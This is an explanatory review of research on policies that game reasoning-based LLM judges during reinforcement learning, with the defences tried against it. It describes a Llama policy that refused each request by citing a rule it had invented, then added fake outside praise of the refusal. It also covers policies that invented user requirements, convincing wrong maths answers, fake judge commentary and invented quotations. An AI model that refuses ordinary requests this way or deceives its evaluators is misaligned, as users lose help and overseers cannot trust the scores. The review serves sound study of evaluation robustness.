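Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused each request by citing a rule it had invented to forbid that very request. It then added text that seemed to come from outside the answer and called the refusal correct. A parent who asked this policy about a feverish baby would probably get no advice, and the reference judge would probably give the refusal a high score.

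After seeing manipulative answers in early experiments, the team had already instructed the reference judge to look for text designed to win a high score and to rate such answers as very poor. They rewrote the prompt several more times to target the new strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

The answers also received inflated scores from a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A model built on the same generation of Llama and almost nine times the policy's size scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and maths problems, the policy scored only 39.1%.

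The two Qwen policies did not reach such scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. One difference could be exposure, as Lyu and colleagues define it, if Llama refused requests more often to begin with, but Liu's team did not measure this.

### Why "strong under the reference judge" does not mean "good"

A reference judge has its own biases. If the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting something that only the training judge rewards. If both rise, the answers may have improved, or the policy may be exploiting biases in both judges. The score curves look the same in either case, so the team would have to read the answers to tell which happened.

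The experiment's design made shared errors likely. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and may have copied its weaknesses too. A policy that exploited such a weakness in the small reasoning judge would also get undeserved high scores from the large reference judge. On this account, the judges without reasoning had different weaknesses, so the tricks that worked on them did not work on the reference judge.

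Alternatively, the reasoning judges may have rejected the simpler tricks during training, leaving only those that could fool a strong judge. The result with GPT-4.1 gives this explanation some support, because a trick that exploited a flaw peculiar to GPT-OSS-120B would not have worked on GPT-4.1. Both explanations could be partly right.

The slow rise before step 700 might still reflect real improvement. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of those earlier policies, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a reasoning judge is a good trainer if the developer stops training early enough.

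### Traces, effort and rubrics

The team varied the judges to find out what made the reference scores rise. The table ranks eight judges by their agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for agreement by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
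| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, long traces | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8 billion, medium traces | 86.0 | Lower on average than with long traces |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the reference judge's traces | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, long traces | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without the reference judge's traces | 85.1 | Fell |
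| 8 billion, short traces | 79.9 | Gamed more severely than with medium traces |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge is a poor guide to the outcome of training, since policies gamed the judge with the highest agreement in the table. In the clearest comparison, the 4-billion-parameter judge with long traces and the 8-billion-parameter judge that never saw the reference judge's traces agreed with the reference judge almost equally well. But the reference judge's scores rose for policies trained with the smaller judge and fell for those trained with the larger.

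Judges trained without the reference judge's traces learned through GRPO alone, so their reward depended on their score and not their reasoning, and bad reasoning could go uncorrected. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models choosing between two answers often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique. In maths, they rarely reached a correct result through invalid steps, because maths problems have many more possible wrong answers. Copying the reference judge's traces supervises the reasoning, but it also gives the judge more opportunity to pick up the reference judge's blind spots. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right.

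Liu and colleagues varied the judges' reasoning effort by having the reference judge reason more briefly and training 8-billion-parameter judges on the shorter traces. Traces averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens gave agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies earned high rewards from the low-effort judge sooner and gamed it more severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies than the low-effort judge, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the judge that had learned from the longest traces.

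The low-effort judge also had less training data, about 125,000 examples instead of 165,000. The team kept only examples where the reference judge gave the same score at low effort as at high effort, which probably excluded many of the difficult ones. The outcome is again the reference judge's score, so the result shows that longer traces helped policies score higher with that judge, whether through better answers or deception.

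Rubrics did not substitute for reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14-billion-parameter judge read it before scoring. This raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after, but the policies still gamed the fine-tuned judge much as they had without rubrics. The judge gave one overall score, the format that trained the best policies in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, so these results do not test a separate verdict on each criterion.

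Many developers use a ready-made judge and have no reference judge to copy. The nearest equivalent here was Qwen3-4B with reasoning but no fine-tuning. Policies trained with this judge quickly earned higher rewards from it, but their scores from the reference judge improved only slightly.

### Judging in pairs, and the cost

Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to pick the better of two answers. On fixed pairs, the judge with reasoning agreed with the reference judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the judge without reasoning. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The Llama policy again gamed the judge without reasoning, but when trained with the reasoning judge it did well according to the reference judge.

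That policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It had learned to add requirements that the user never stated and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's wishes and mark the competing answer down for not meeting them.

Two safeguards in the benchmark did not expose the deception. The first adjusts scores for style, such as length and formatting, but it lowered the policy's scores by only 8 to 11 points, from 99.2% and 97.2%. On hard prompts, the judge is also instructed to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. A similar remedy worked for Zhou, but it relied on matching short final answers, which open-ended tasks lack.

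Pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware, because the judge had to compare every answer in a group with every other. Even separate scoring takes a lot of compute with a reasoning judge. The team used 32 A100 processors to train a policy and another 32 to run the judge for about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 processor-hours in total. The judge's traces average 982 tokens, so it writes about 7,900 tokens to score one group of eight answers.

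*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) arranges answers in a ring and judges only neighbours. With 16 answers this takes 16 calls, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appears once in each position, which cancels any bias towards one position. But each answer meets only two others, so a good one placed between two better ones may lose both comparisons. To limit drift, the developers kept the model from step 20, although another checkpoint scored higher with the judge. Step 20 is long before the sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though steps in different set-ups are not equivalent.

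### The opposite ranking in creative writing

A literature search in December 2026 found no exact replication. The closest test, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), reached the opposite ranking. It trained policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose between two stories. At every size, judges that reasoned before choosing agreed more often with the reference judge on fixed pairs. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies were better when trained with judges that only named a winner.

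Policies trained with reasoning judges led by an average of 126 Elo points at their peak, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. They also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. Even among checkpoints of the same judge, the more accurate one didn't always train a better policy. One reasoning judge's step-250 checkpoint, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than its step-300 checkpoint, with 82.3%.

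Differences between the reference judges help reconcile the two experiments. Raychev and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gave its verdict without reasoning, so their reasoning judges had no traces to copy and learned through GRPO alone, like the judges that policies exploited in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In both experiments, the judges that did best worked the same way as the reference judge. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences may explain part of the lead.

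This remains a hypothesis, because their two kinds of judge also differed in training method. It has some support from a check with another judge, a much larger Qwen3 model. When that model compared stories from the policies' best checkpoints, the policies trained without reasoning won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference. In one setting, the policy trained without reasoning received high reference scores even though 94% of its stories opened with the same line.

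### Wrong answers that fool other judges

Answers that mislead one judge can also mislead judges that never learned from it. Zhou trained a policy on its own judgements, and it learned to make convincing errors. Afterwards, a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same model family accepted 77% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 57%. When Zhou trained the policy against a panel of three judges from different developers, a fourth judge that had no part in the reward accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

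These answers were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and were on average shorter than the wrong answers that had passed before training. They contained no invented rules or self-praise, so a filter for manipulative text would miss them. The Llama policy's refusals would be obvious to anyone who read a few, and a developer could write a rule against them. The policy might then find another exploit, as policies did when Lyu and colleagues blocked the one in use.

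### A test with a larger policy

Liu and colleagues' policies had at most 8 billion parameters, and their judges were trained to copy the model that evaluated the result. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to commercial training. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker public model that reasoned before its verdict. Each answer's reward was the average of eight sampled verdicts. The team used the correct answers only to measure the outcome.

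The policy learned to exploit this judge too. Its reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Choosing a judge that reasons at length therefore doesn't guarantee long reasoning throughout training, since a policy can learn to write answers that the judge examines less closely.

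Reasoning seemed to slow the decline. When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's thinking and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy gamed the judge sooner. They made both changes together, so either could be responsible. Showing the judge two solutions at once also led to faster gaming than showing it one.

The experiment thus supports Liu and colleagues' finding that a policy can learn to mislead a reasoning judge, even one that is not a copy of the evaluator, which is the part of their result that matters most for real training. It doesn't show how soon this would happen with medical advice or stories. GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all date from 2025, and current judges may be harder to fool.

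### Attempts at a sturdier judge

Kenton and colleagues addressed this by training a critic along with the policy. The same model plays both roles, solving the problem under one prompt and criticising the solution under another. The judge reads the solution and the criticism. If six of its eight verdicts accept the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two. More importantly for a developer without an answer key, accuracy stayed near its peak, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

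In early runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's length bias by writing longer criticisms, and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the judge's thinking was switched off, the critic also invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. The method is slower too, because half of each batch trains the critic and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. Critics that did not learn during training gave no improvement over the baseline.

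Another approach is to keep training the judge. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learns alongside the policy to recognise reference answers, and the reward is its estimate of how likely an answer is to be one of them. On tasks with a hidden automatic check, this sometimes matched or beat training on the check. The results depended on a large enough judge and enough joint training. This judge does not reason at length, and the method needs good reference answers. It also rewards resemblance to those answers, and a grant proposal can resemble good ones without having a sound idea.

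*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a judge for scientific ideas that uses separate agents to break down an idea, criticise it and combine the findings. The paper compares more than 50 prompting strategies and favours one that misses some valid ideas over one that accepts bad ones, because accepting a bad idea can teach the policy to earn reward without producing good ideas. The risk of this choice, shown by Yue and Vance's experiment with the capitals of former states, is that the policy may stop proposing one kind of good idea if the judge keeps rejecting it.

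Having the judge commit to its own solution first also has limits, even when solutions can be checked. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far their acceptance rate for the chosen program exceeded its real pass rate. Committing first cut the excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

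Wang and colleagues at Qwen instead rewarded the judge for giving the same reasons as human experts. As part of their evidence that this trains better policies, they report a 7% improvement on the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2 over training with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts. But the Llama policy that refused its users' requests scored 89.6% on the same part, so the improvement could come from better writing or from writing that misleads the benchmark's judge. Human ratings of the two policies' stories would help to distinguish these explanations.
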